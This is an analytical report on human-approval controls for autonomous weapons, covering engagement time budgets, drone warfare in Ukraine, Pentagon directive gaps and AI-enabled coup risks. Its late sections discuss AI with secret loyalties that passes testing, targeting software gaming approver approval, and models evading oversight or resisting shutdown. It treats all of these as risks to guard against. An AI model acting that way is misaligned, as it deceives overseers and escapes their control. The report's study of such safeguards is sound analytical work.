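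A report on a wrongful shot can prevent another, though it can't undo the first. The two Patriot shootdowns were ten days apart, which gave commanders time to change the rules, but the change they made didn't work. A stricter reporting rule would suspend automatic authority after the first engagement until a superior had reviewed it. That would be reasonable for a base that sees one drone a week, but it could be fatal for a ship facing a salvo, where the suspension would have to wait until the attack was over.

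In theory, a commander with pre-delegated authority loses it as soon as the president is back in contact. Feaver and Geers think this would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. The commander may already have given orders, and part of the force may not hear that the situation has changed. The 1959 instructions to the Atlantic commander dealt with some of this by having him warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, but nobody could have recalled a ballistic missile.

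A machine can give up authority more reliably than a general can, because engineers can program it to return to "hold" when a link recovers or a timer runs out. But this safeguard depends on the people who set the timer. If renewing an automatic mode takes one click and letting it lapse might lead to the loss of the ship, the crew will renew it every time.

### Who can decline?

An officer with permission to fire can still decide not to. McNamara feared that a commander would mistake an accident for an attack, but a commander who saw only one explosion could wait and make another phone call. Software that treats an explosion and a dead telephone line as proof of war can wait and check only if its designers anticipated that situation.

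People can also exceed the authority they are given. General Curtis LeMay, Power's predecessor, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike, but Eisenhower's instructions were for responding to attacks. An automatic gun won't start a preventive war on its own initiative, but it will fire at a false track that meets its criteria, and so will every other gun with the same software.

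How much a military loses by replacing the officer therefore depends on whether the officer could realistically have declined to fire. A sailor with four seconds to judge an incoming missile has almost no real chance to decline, and the ship's gun must fire in time. An operator whose munition has been circling for half an hour could look at the camera, ask about the bus beside the tank and call off the attack. If the military lets the munition attack without the operator's approval, it gives up that check to save a few seconds it may not have needed.

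## What do extra approvals cost in speed and effectiveness?

The effect of an extra approval depends on how long it takes compared with the time available. It makes little difference when a force plans to bomb a bridge the next day, but it may lead to the loss of a ship when a missile is 90 seconds away. Planners can make the comparison with a time budget, which adds up the time for detection, classification, approval and the weapon's flight.

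### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

Suppose a missile flies 5 meters above the sea toward a ship whose radar is 20 meters above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it comes over the horizon. Radar waves bend slightly around that curve, so the distance in kilometers at which the missile appears is roughly

*d* = 4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28,

with both heights in meters. At 300 meters per second, the missile reaches the ship about 90 seconds later.

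All the figures in this example are illustrative. The crew takes 10 seconds to confirm the radar track and 10 more to classify it, and each approver takes 10 seconds. Interceptors fly at 600 meters per second and must hit the missile at least 3 kilometers from the ship. If one misses, the crew needs 5 seconds to notice. The table gives times in seconds since the missile appeared.

| Event | One approver | Two approvers in turn |
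|---|---|---|
| Crew confirms the track | 10 | 10 |
| Crew classifies it as a missile | 20 | 20 |
| Approval of the first shot | 30 | 40 |
| First interceptor reaches the missile | 51 | 57 |
| Crew sees that it missed | 56 | 62 |
| Approval of a second shot | 66 | 82 |
| Second interceptor reaches the missile | 74, about 5 km away | 86, about 2 km away (too close) |

A ship that must wait for an extra approver may have time to fire only one interceptor at an incoming missile instead of two. If each interceptor independently has a 70 percent chance of hitting, losing the second shot lowers the chance of stopping the missile from 91 percent to 70 percent.

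Letting one approval cover both shots would avoid most of this loss. The approvers would then have about 42 seconds, which is plenty for two people. If each shot needs its own approval, they have only about 17 seconds each time before the second shot becomes impossible. Better sensors would also give them more time. A radar aircraft at 3,000 meters could in principle see the same missile from about 235 kilometers away, roughly 13 minutes before it arrives.

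The setting also affects how much approval a weapon needs. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, considers a frigate's defenses under human control even in autonomous mode if they fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles, for brief periods, on the open sea. For an AI-aided tank gun in a city, he would require a well-informed person to trigger every shell.

### Forty drones in two minutes

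Now suppose 40 drones approach at once. The crew has 120 seconds to approve shots, each approval takes 10 seconds, and there are enough launchers to fire at every approved target. These figures are illustrative too.

If each approval takes 10 seconds, one person can approve 12 targets in two minutes, and two people working separately can approve 24. If both must approve each target, one after the other, they finish the first after 20 seconds and another every 10 seconds after that, for a total of 11. In general, if each person takes *t* seconds per target, *k* people can approve *kT*/*t* targets in *T* seconds by working separately, but only *T*/*t* − (*k* − 1) if all of them must approve each target in sequence.

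| Rule | Targets cleared | Drones left |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves | 12 | 28 |
| Two people approve different targets | 24 | 16 |
| Two people approve each target in turn | 11 | 29 |
| Two people approve groups of five in turn | 40 | 0 |

Requiring both people on duty to approve each target cuts the number cleared by more than half. Approving the drones in groups solves the capacity problem, since both people can review eight groups in 90 seconds. But each person then has ten seconds to judge five tracks and could easily miss a friendly aircraft among them. The usual response is pre-delegation, in which the crew turns on an automatic mode and the software selects the targets.

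Attacks on this scale are realistic. In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire*, a Ukrainian captain says that more than 5,000 Shahed attack drones fly over Ukraine each month, or about 170 a day. But defenders may have more time than in the example. A drone flying at 50 meters per second takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometers, so defenders who detect it that far out could approve many more shots.

### What the US Air Force measured

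The Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas comparing battle staff with and without AI tools. The experiments measured how fast people and software produce plans, a step that comes before approval.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 attack plans in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute, with 97% viable for the best tool |
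| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time |

All of these figures come from the military. A general gave reporters the DASH 2 figures, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The DASH 3 figures come from the program office, through Henley, in the Air Force public affairs article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Seven teams built tools for DASH 3, and the 97 percent is the best result, not the average. The scenario was simulated, and the organizers had to add the effects of weather by hand. The MASH figure is one participant's estimate, published in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* while analysts were still working through the data.

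Accounts of the AI's accuracy in DASH 2 differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* states that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because people make many mistakes too. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the plans people made were viable.

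Faster planning makes each approval a larger share of the total time. Suppose a careful review takes two minutes. If staff need 16 minutes to make a plan, a second review lengthens the process from 18 minutes to 20. If software makes the plan in 8 seconds, a second review lengthens the process from just over two minutes to just over four. A commander will notice the delay much more in the second case, even though the attack is ready in less than a quarter of the time it used to take. A military could use some of the time AI saves for a second review and still be much faster than before.

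A human reviewer could not keep up with everything the software produces. Two companies' tools in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost 17 hours to look at 6,000 solutions. In practice, people would see a shortlist, and the software would filter out the rest.

### Jamming and terminal autonomy in Ukraine

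Combat data from Ukraine suggest that having to keep a radio link to the weapon hinders attacks far more than waiting for someone to approve them. Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera.

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that during his six months with a Ukrainian drone team, 43 percent of its sorties hit the intended target and exploded, while enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. These figures come from a single team, and he does not give the number of sorties.

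Even in the best conditions, his team took about 15 minutes from request to strike. A second approval lasting 30 seconds would have added about 3 percent to that time. The team sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency, and a quarter of its drones had faults that prevented takeoff. Most sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. A good mortar crew could have fired in under five minutes, so commanders had a faster option that needed no autonomy.

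Russia and Ukraine have worked since at least mid-2023 on drones that can finish an attack after losing the pilot's signal, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). With this capability, called terminal autonomy, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on, and software then steers the drone into it. Because the pilot has picked the target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous under US policy.

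CSIS's 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Some interviewees work for companies that make the systems, so these figures may be optimistic.

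Jajcay's statistics offer a rough check on CSIS's figures. If terminal autonomy had saved every drone that the enemy jammed, and those drones had hit as often as the rest, his team's success rate would have risen from 43 percent to about 62 percent. One likely source of the remaining improvement that CSIS reports is that the software makes flying easier for unskilled pilots. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots without the software at 30 to 50 percent, which fits the 43 percent that Jajcay's team achieved.

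A person can still choose the target without sacrificing any of this gain. Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with small jammers that reach only 200 to 300 meters, while the software can typically lock on from a kilometer away. The pilot can therefore approve the target before the drone enters the jamming, but may lose the chance to abort. At 25 meters per second, a drone needs 40 seconds to cover the last kilometer, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

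One widely used Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, also requires the crew to enter a PIN before each mission to turn on the targeting function, according to manufacturers that CSIS interviewed. This adds a few seconds on the ground and stops an enemy who captures the drone from using that function.

Terminal autonomy has since become common. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range drones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. Pilots still do most of the flying. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian article on how jamming has driven the use of AI, reports that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

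Some drones can also resist jamming while keeping a person in control until impact. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. Jajcay notes that the cable can snag and that a drone with 10 kilometers of it costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. Ordinary radio links have also worked better than Jajcay's figures suggest. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* argues that interference with control signals has not broken Ukraine's small-drone operations, although the video link remains vulnerable.

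Weapons can also become more accurate for reasons other than AI. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, which researchers attribute to better satellite navigation.

### What an approval costs at each point

| Where the approval sits | Time it adds during an attack | When it does most harm |
|---|---|---|
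| Before fielding | None | The enemy adapts faster than the reviewers work |
| Before launch | None once the weapon is flying | The target appears suddenly or moves |
| At lock-on | Seconds | Jamming cuts the link before the pilot can see the target |
| For every defensive shot | Seconds per shot | Attacks are very fast or arrive in large numbers |

A months-long review before fielding may leave a weapon out of date when it arrives, though it does not slow any shot. Molloy writes that each side in Ukraine adapts within weeks. In 2023, FPV drones mostly used the 868 and 915 megahertz radio bands, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A drone that spent a year in review could have emerged with a radio that jammers on the front already covered. Reviewers can limit this risk by approving a design that lets engineers update the radio and software without restarting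 the review, as Directive 3000.09 allows for smaller changes.

An extra approval before launch does little to weaken a strike on a target that can't move, such as the Russian refineries Ukraine hits with long-range drones. An operator of the Lyutyi drone told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, with satellite images, air defense positions and minute-by-minute instructions. He described one target more than 1,250 kilometers away. Even at 300 kilometers per hour, the flight would take over four hours. An extra hour for a second officer to read the plan would rarely matter unless bad weather was closing in.

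Approval at lock-on adds little delay if the pilot is already watching the target. Requiring a second person to confirm the target is harder because FPV drones can't hover or fly slowly. At 25 meters per second, a drone covers 250 meters of its approach during a ten-second wait. A second person who watches the same video from the start could answer faster, and Jajcay's team already had a navigator who could usually see the video.

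Approval requirements can do the most damage when the shots are defensive. In the 40-drone example, a rule requiring two people to approve each target lets 29 drones through. Training that halved the approval time to five seconds would let the pair approve 23 of the 40 targets, but no amount of training would bring the number of drones that get through close to zero.

### Would an opponent without these controls win?

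Supporters of greater autonomy argue that a force that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. Sauer, who favors regulation, says the hope of finding and attacking targets at machine speed is arguably the main reason militaries want autonomous weapons. Militaries also hope that one person could control dozens or hundreds of drones, and that drones without radio links would be harder to detect and jam.

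Russia's development of AI-enabled weapons gives the argument some support. Besides the V2U, Russia unveiled the Geran-4 in 2026, a drone that detects and strikes targets on its own, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) summarizes a CSIS report on how Russia tests available AI tools in combat and then expands the use of those that work.

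Ukrainian leaders expect the race to speed up. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, warned that Ukraine had less than two years to master AI drones before autonomous weapons made the battlefield "totally ruthless", according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

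How much an approval delay matters in a duel depends on how long the weapons take to arrive. Suppose two opponents spot each other at the same moment, and one must wait ten seconds for approval. The faster side can prevent the other from firing only if its weapon arrives within those ten seconds. A tank shell traveling at 1,600 meters per second covers 2 kilometers in just over a second, so it can hit the slower tank before that tank is allowed to fire. A drone flying at 30 meters per second takes five and a half minutes to cover 10 kilometers, so the slower drone team still has time to launch.

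By this measure, the competitive argument is strong for close combat between armored vehicles and for missile defense, but weak for most drone attacks, where flying to the target takes much longer than approving the attack. The argument about radio links is better, because a force that can't communicate with its drones can't approve a strike once they are in flight. But terminal autonomy meets much of the need to operate without a link while leaving the choice of target to a person.

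Recent fighting is also evidence against a decisive edge from removing human approval. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, largely because it had expanded its drone operations, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Their example of useful autonomy is the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module that can continue an attack without a data link after a person has chosen the target. The two armies differ in much more than their approval rules, and Ukraine's gains also owe a lot to the range and number of its drones, so this is not a clean test. But the gains show that an army can advance with drones while people still choose the targets.

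An advantage from autonomy might not last long either. Sauer points out that autonomy is mostly software, which others can easily copy or steal. An army that gave up its controls to get ahead could soon face an enemy with the same weapons and no controls of its own.

### The cost of shooting too soon

Removing an approval also has drawbacks, including attacks on one's own side. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the best-known case, but haste causes smaller losses every day. Jajcay writes that Ukrainian soldiers with portable jammers often switched them on as soon as they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. About 3 percent of his team's sorties failed because nobody had warned the team that friendly jammers would be on.

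The saturation example shows how to weigh such losses against missed targets. Suppose one of the 40 tracks is a friendly aircraft, and each approver wrongly approves 1 percent of bad requests, independently of the other. Two people working separately would fire at that aircraft in about 0.6 percent of raids. Requiring both to approve each target would almost remove the risk, but the crew would fail to engage 13 more drones in every raid. It would give up about 2,200 shots at drones for each friendly aircraft it spared, far too many to justify the second approval.

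If approvers accept half of the machine's wrong labels, the loss falls to about 56 shots, and a second approval starts to look reasonable. Most of that benefit comes from firing at fewer targets rather than from the second person's judgment. A crew that distrusts its classification software might do better to exclude tracks that resemble aircraft and approve the rest quickly.

Unintended escalation could do far more harm than the loss of a single aircraft. Jürgen Altmann wrote in 2004 that autonomous weapons on both sides would create "strong pressures for fast attack". He and Sauer developed the argument in a 2017 article, which Sauer's later paper draws on. They compare autonomous weapons to trading algorithms, which sometimes react to one another and cause a "flash crash" before anyone can step in. Financial regulators can limit the damage, but no such authority oversees two hostile armies.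 A similar chain of reactions between weapons could start a war that neither government intended.

Sauer cites a RAND Corporation wargame in which players set their forces to "full auto" to signal resolve. In one case, the automated forces responded to an unforeseen situation with force the players did not want to use. The wargame shows how a setting meant to deter an enemy could start a fight, though a single game can't show how likely that is.

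Sauer's other example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system reported American missile launches. Petrov thought the attack looked odd and did not fully trust the system, so he reported it as a false alarm. Sauer argues that removing people from the process would remove this ability to recognize a strange situation. The case is good evidence for approvals by people who have time to think and a reason to doubt the machine, but it is much less informative about a sailor who has ten seconds to judge a radar track.

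The comparison with trading is also limited because algorithms can trade thousands of times a second, while weapons take time to reach their targets. If two forces 100 kilometers apart fire missiles at 300 meters per second, each missile takes about five and a half minutes to arrive. A commander could use that time to decide whether to strike back, if the defenses can deal with the incoming missile without waiting for the same commander. Requiring approval for retaliation but not for shooting down missiles would slow escalation without weakening defense much, as long as the defenses don't mistake an aircraft for a missile.

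In 2019, the US Air Force's chief of staff presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite found the ship, other systems passed along its position, and the only human decision was whether an American destroyer should fire. Removing that decision might have saved a few seconds, but the missile would still have needed several minutes to reach a target 100 kilometers away.

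## Which dangers do these controls stop, and which do they miss?

Second approvers and arming locks work best against accidents and unauthorized use. They do much less when a commander properly authorizes an attack but the weapon hits the wrong target. Unlawful orders from senior leaders are also hard to stop, because they usually control the keys.

The table shows ratings for five controls against six dangers. "Strong" means that a well-run control should stop most cases, "partial" some, and "weak" few. The "second human" column shows what a second approver adds to the first. These ratings are judgments, since nobody has tested most of the combinations.

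| Danger | Senior review | Approval per attack | Second human | Arming lock | Machine veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue insider | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Accidental firing | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Misidentified target | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| Hacked or captured weapon | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Unlawful order from the top | Weak | Partial | Weak | None | Weak |
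| AI system with unintended aims | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |

The two "strong" ratings are for the dangers that nuclear planners designed these controls to prevent.

### The less obvious ratings

A second approver protects well against a rogue insider only if the insider has to act in front of that person. A programmer can secretly alter the recognition software without the consent of anyone at the launcher, and both approvers may later accept the altered software's claim that a target is a tank. Directive 3000.09 lists enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the causes of weapon failure. Having a second engineer check every software change would guard against such tampering better than adding another officer at the launcher. The lock is rated only "partial" because insiders may have the code, as Minuteman crews apparently once did.

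According to Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, requiring explicit consent would have kept the launcher from firing as soon as it became ready. But no number of approvers can stop a wiring fault that fires a weapon without their input. A lock in the arming circuit can still work in that case, at least until someone unlocks the munition for an attack.

Requiring a second approver merits a "partial" rating for preventing strikes on misidentified targets only if that person has a separate source of information. If both approvers look at the same screen, "weak" would be a fairer rating.

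A hacker who controls the weapon's main computer can bypass human approval or show both approvers false information. A lock on a separate circuit may survive such an attack, but a lock that is just a setting on the same computer won't. Hacking can also affect more weapons than theft, because a corrupted software update could compromise every munition that receives it. The senior review helps because officials must check the weapon's cybersecurity and its protection against tampering.

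An arming lock does not stop an unlawful order from national leaders and can make one easier to enforce. If these leaders hold the keys, they can unlock the munitions of loyal units and leave the rest locked. The lock would stop a mutinous unit from firing whether the unit was trying to overthrow the government or defend the constitution.

### When the use is authorized and the effect is wrong

A crew that launches a nuclear missile knows roughly what it will do, because the missile has a set target and a warhead of known power. The crew mainly needs to know whether the order is genuine, and codes and second officers can help confirm that. A genuine order to use an autonomous weapon may still leave open what the weapon will attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac explain that the weapon's surroundings partly trigger the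 use of force. The people who configure and launch it therefore won't necessarily know the exact target, place or time.

The directive's term for the resulting error is an "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It includes unacceptable harm to bystanders. The definition does not depend on permission, so an attack with every required signature can still be an unintended engagement.

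A second key may then achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that a force launches 1,000 tank-hunting munitions on proper orders, and 3 percent of them hit something other than a tank. A rogue officer launches one more at a target of his own choosing, which brings the total to 31 wrongful attacks. A second key that stops 99 percent of rogue launches lowers the expected number to about 30, whereas software that makes a third fewer recognition errors lowers it to 21. For nuclear weapons, a second key matters more than better recognition software, because authorized launches are extremely rare and a single rogue launch could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

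Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a force can use autonomous weapons lawfully only if it can foresee their effects reliably enough, limit those effects as the law requires, and trace them back to the people responsible. Testing before fielding helps a force foresee the effects, and a signed order that restricts the area and duration of use helps limit them. A second signature mainly helps trace them, but it can also make responsibility less clear. If one officer approves the area and another the target type, each can blame the other when the munition hits a bus. Boulanin and colleagues note that states have not settled how individual contributions combine when several people help decide to use such a weapon.

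They also describe a disagreement about what the law of war requires. On one reading, it regulates only effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other, it also requires people to make certain judgments themselves. Human approval could then be necessary even where a machine made fewer mistakes, and a hurried click would hardly satisfy the requirement. The table does not address this question, since it rates controls only by which wrongful attacks they would prevent.

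### What falls outside the directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and unguided munitions, among other things. More than one exclusion can apply to the same strike. Suppose an unarmed drone photographs a vehicle, and software at headquarters labels it a tank and puts it at the top of a target list. An officer approves the target and a gun crew fires an ordinary shell. The drone and the shell are outside the directive, and so is the software if the Pentagon doesn't class it as a weapon system. Yet the software has influenced the choice of target about as much as the recognition system in a loitering munition would.

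The law of war and the commander's engagement authority still apply to that attack. But the directive doesn't require anyone to test the headquarters software in realistic conditions or check that its users can understand it, though it would for a weapon.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets through the munitions it commands. CSIS makes this proposal even though it wants the military to adopt more autonomy. The definition would cover software that fires a weapon itself but not software that only recommends a target, because a person still decides whether to engage. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Taken literally, that could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers, and reviewers would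 soon have far too many systems to review. It would be more practical to draw the boundary at software that nominates or ranks particular people or objects for attack.

Newer products make the boundary harder to draw. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It is unclear how the directive would classify such a system. One agent might move a surveillance drone, request a damage estimate and reserve a missile before anyone sees a recommendation. Each step looks administrative, but together they make one attack much easier to approve than the alternatives.

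Rules for such software could also come from outside the directive. The White House memorandum of June 5 also ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems, with requirements for implementation and reporting. The memorandum uses "controllable" to describe AI that people can monitor and correct. General rules of this kind could cover targeting software without requiring three senior officials to sign for each program. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports on a letter in which Democrats expressed concern that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that faulty operations may have resulted.

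The senior review excludes cyber weapons, although cyberattacks can also kill, for instance by cutting power to a hospital. Approval at launch may be a poor safeguard for these weapons because some of them spread. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. A second officer who agreed to its release could not have called it back. Other rules do govern American cyber operations.

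### When an update changes the weapon

Software updates can make an approved weapon behave differently, and to address this the directive mostly requires more testing. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new "operating states" (what the weapon is doing at a given moment) and for changes in how it moves between them.

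Suppose the tank hunter has four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. An update lets it switch from returning to searching if it spots a tank on the way home. The update adds no new state, but the weapon can now begin another hunt after the operator thinks the mission is over. Under the directive, such a change may require a new operational test of the whole system.

Retraining can be harder to check because it may change the weapon's behavior without adding a state or a new route between states. The tank hunter still goes from tracking to attacking when it recognizes a tank, but the new software may recognize different things as tanks. If an update raised the chance of mistaking a bus for a tank from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, testers who showed the weapon 100 independent pictures of buses would have about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no mistakes. They would need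 about 300 pictures for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. They would then have to repeat the test for ambulances, tractors and everything else that might be on the battlefield.

A lock could compare the software's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version and block arming if they differ. This would stop an unapproved update but not an approved one with a hidden fault.

Updates may also become more frequent. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8. If weapons programs use AI to write code faster, they will also have to test it faster, or the tests will cover less of what has changed.

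### Fewer soldiers who can refuse

Armies have an informal safeguard that the columns above omit. A leader who wants to use force unlawfully usually needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, commanders of the KGB's Alpha Group balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters, but the army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

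Refusals can also influence other soldiers. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups depend heavily on coordination, because soldiers try to join the side they expect to win. A unit that openly stays in its barracks therefore gives other units a reason to do the same. If a drone operator refuses to launch, the grounded drone doesn't signal this to anyone, because observers can't tell a refusal from a flat battery.

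CSIS estimates that a strike by one small drone in Ukraine or Russia typically takes three to six people, so 1,000 simultaneous strikes would take 3,000 to 6,000. CSIS sees software as the way to reduce this number, which would greatly help a country short of soldiers. If one person could direct 100 drones, ten people could carry out the same 1,000 strikes.

When an operation needs fewer people, a leader can more easily staff it with only those willing to obey. Suppose an army has 15,000 soldiers and half of them would obey an unlawful order. If the operation needs 10,000 people, the leader is 2,500 short. If it needs only 100 people and a large number of drones, the leader can choose them from 7,500 willing soldiers. A two-person rule would raise the requirement to 200, which the leader could still easily fill. This is why a second human is rated only "weak" against an order from the top.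 The second person would be a stronger safeguard if they belonged to an organization whose staff the leader couldn't choose.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision, now before Congress, meant to keep people in charge of lethal force. Such a rule keeps a person who can refuse, but it doesn't keep the thousands of people whose cooperation a leader would once have needed.

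The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), could concentrate control further. Putting many drones under one headquarters would make them easier to coordinate in a war and, in principle, easier to misuse. How much easier would depend on whether other commands kept their own drones.

### Proposals to prevent AI-enabled coups

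*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three routes. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass security tests and join a coup after deployment. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to AI that is better than people at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

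Under these proposals, AI developers should set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has a monopoly. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

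Buying drones from several providers would limit the damage from a secret loyalty. If three companies each supplied a third of the drones, a hidden instruction in one company's software would affect only that third, provided the companies didn't all build on the same AI model. The June memorandum also calls for diverse suppliers, though mainly so that the military doesn't depend on one vendor. But diversity does little against a president or general who openly controls all three fleets. The relevant proposal for that danger is a rule built into the weapons, such as a refusal to attack the legislature.

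This amounts to a machine veto, which would be hard to apply in a coup, when both sides may claim to be the lawful government. A weapon that refused orders whenever their legality was in dispute could leave a country undefended during a constitutional crisis, and an enemy might try to provoke one. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, which it defines as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". A weapon that refused a plainly unlawful order would arguably fit that definition, but the memorandum doesn't explain who decides if the software classifies an order as unlawful and the president disputes it.

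A few narrow prohibitions would avoid some of these disputes. For example, software could block armed drones from operating around the legislature and the supreme court unless officials from two branches of government both sign with separate keys. Nobody should be able to change the rule alone. This could raise the machine veto's rating against unlawful orders to "partial". The rule would not protect opposition leaders at home or a crowd in another city.

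Armies will need mechanics, drivers and guards for a long time, and some may think this makes the whole scenario remote. These people could refuse to fuel or load the drones, which would seriously hinder a long campaign but would be much less of an obstacle to a coup that lasts one night. A mechanic also has no reason to refuse if the drone seems to be for an exercise.

Researchers also disagree about which danger should take priority. Filan (2025) describes Davidson's subject in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* as "the threat of humans using AI to stage a coup". Many researchers worry more that AI systems might seize power for themselves. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that the two dangers are linked, because a leader who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to control them at the same time. If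 the systems had other aims, the attempt would make it very easy for them to take power for themselves. On this argument, keeping many people in the chain of command protects against both dangers.

### An AI system that pursues something else

Software can pursue the wrong goal without seeking power. For example, targeting software trained to maximize the number of its recommendations that officers approve could learn to present doubtful vehicles from whichever angle makes them look most like tanks. A careful approver could easily spot some ordinary recognition errors, but these errors would occur mainly where the approver was least likely to notice them, because the training had favored those cases. Approval per attack therefore gets only a "partial" rating, and a second approver who sees the same presentation adds little.

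In tests, some advanced AI models have evaded oversight or resisted attempts to stop them. The risk that AI used with weapons would do the same remains hypothetical, and it applies more to general-purpose planning software at headquarters than to a small program that recognizes tanks.

The directive requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These safeguards work if the behavior shows up in testing or somebody notices it in time. An AI system that behaved well in testing but differently in the field could pass the senior review with all six signatures.

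A machine veto is weak protection against an AI model with dangerous aims if the veto runs on a copy of that model, since the copy may share those aims. A simple no-strike list on a separate computer would do better, provided the munition worked out its own position without relying on the planning software.

The arming lock also works without the AI system's cooperation. If an order lasts two hours, the munition is locked in the third hour, whatever the planning software recommends. But if a busy headquarters gives the same AI system the signing key and the job of renewing orders, the lock will accept the system's signature just as it would an officer's.
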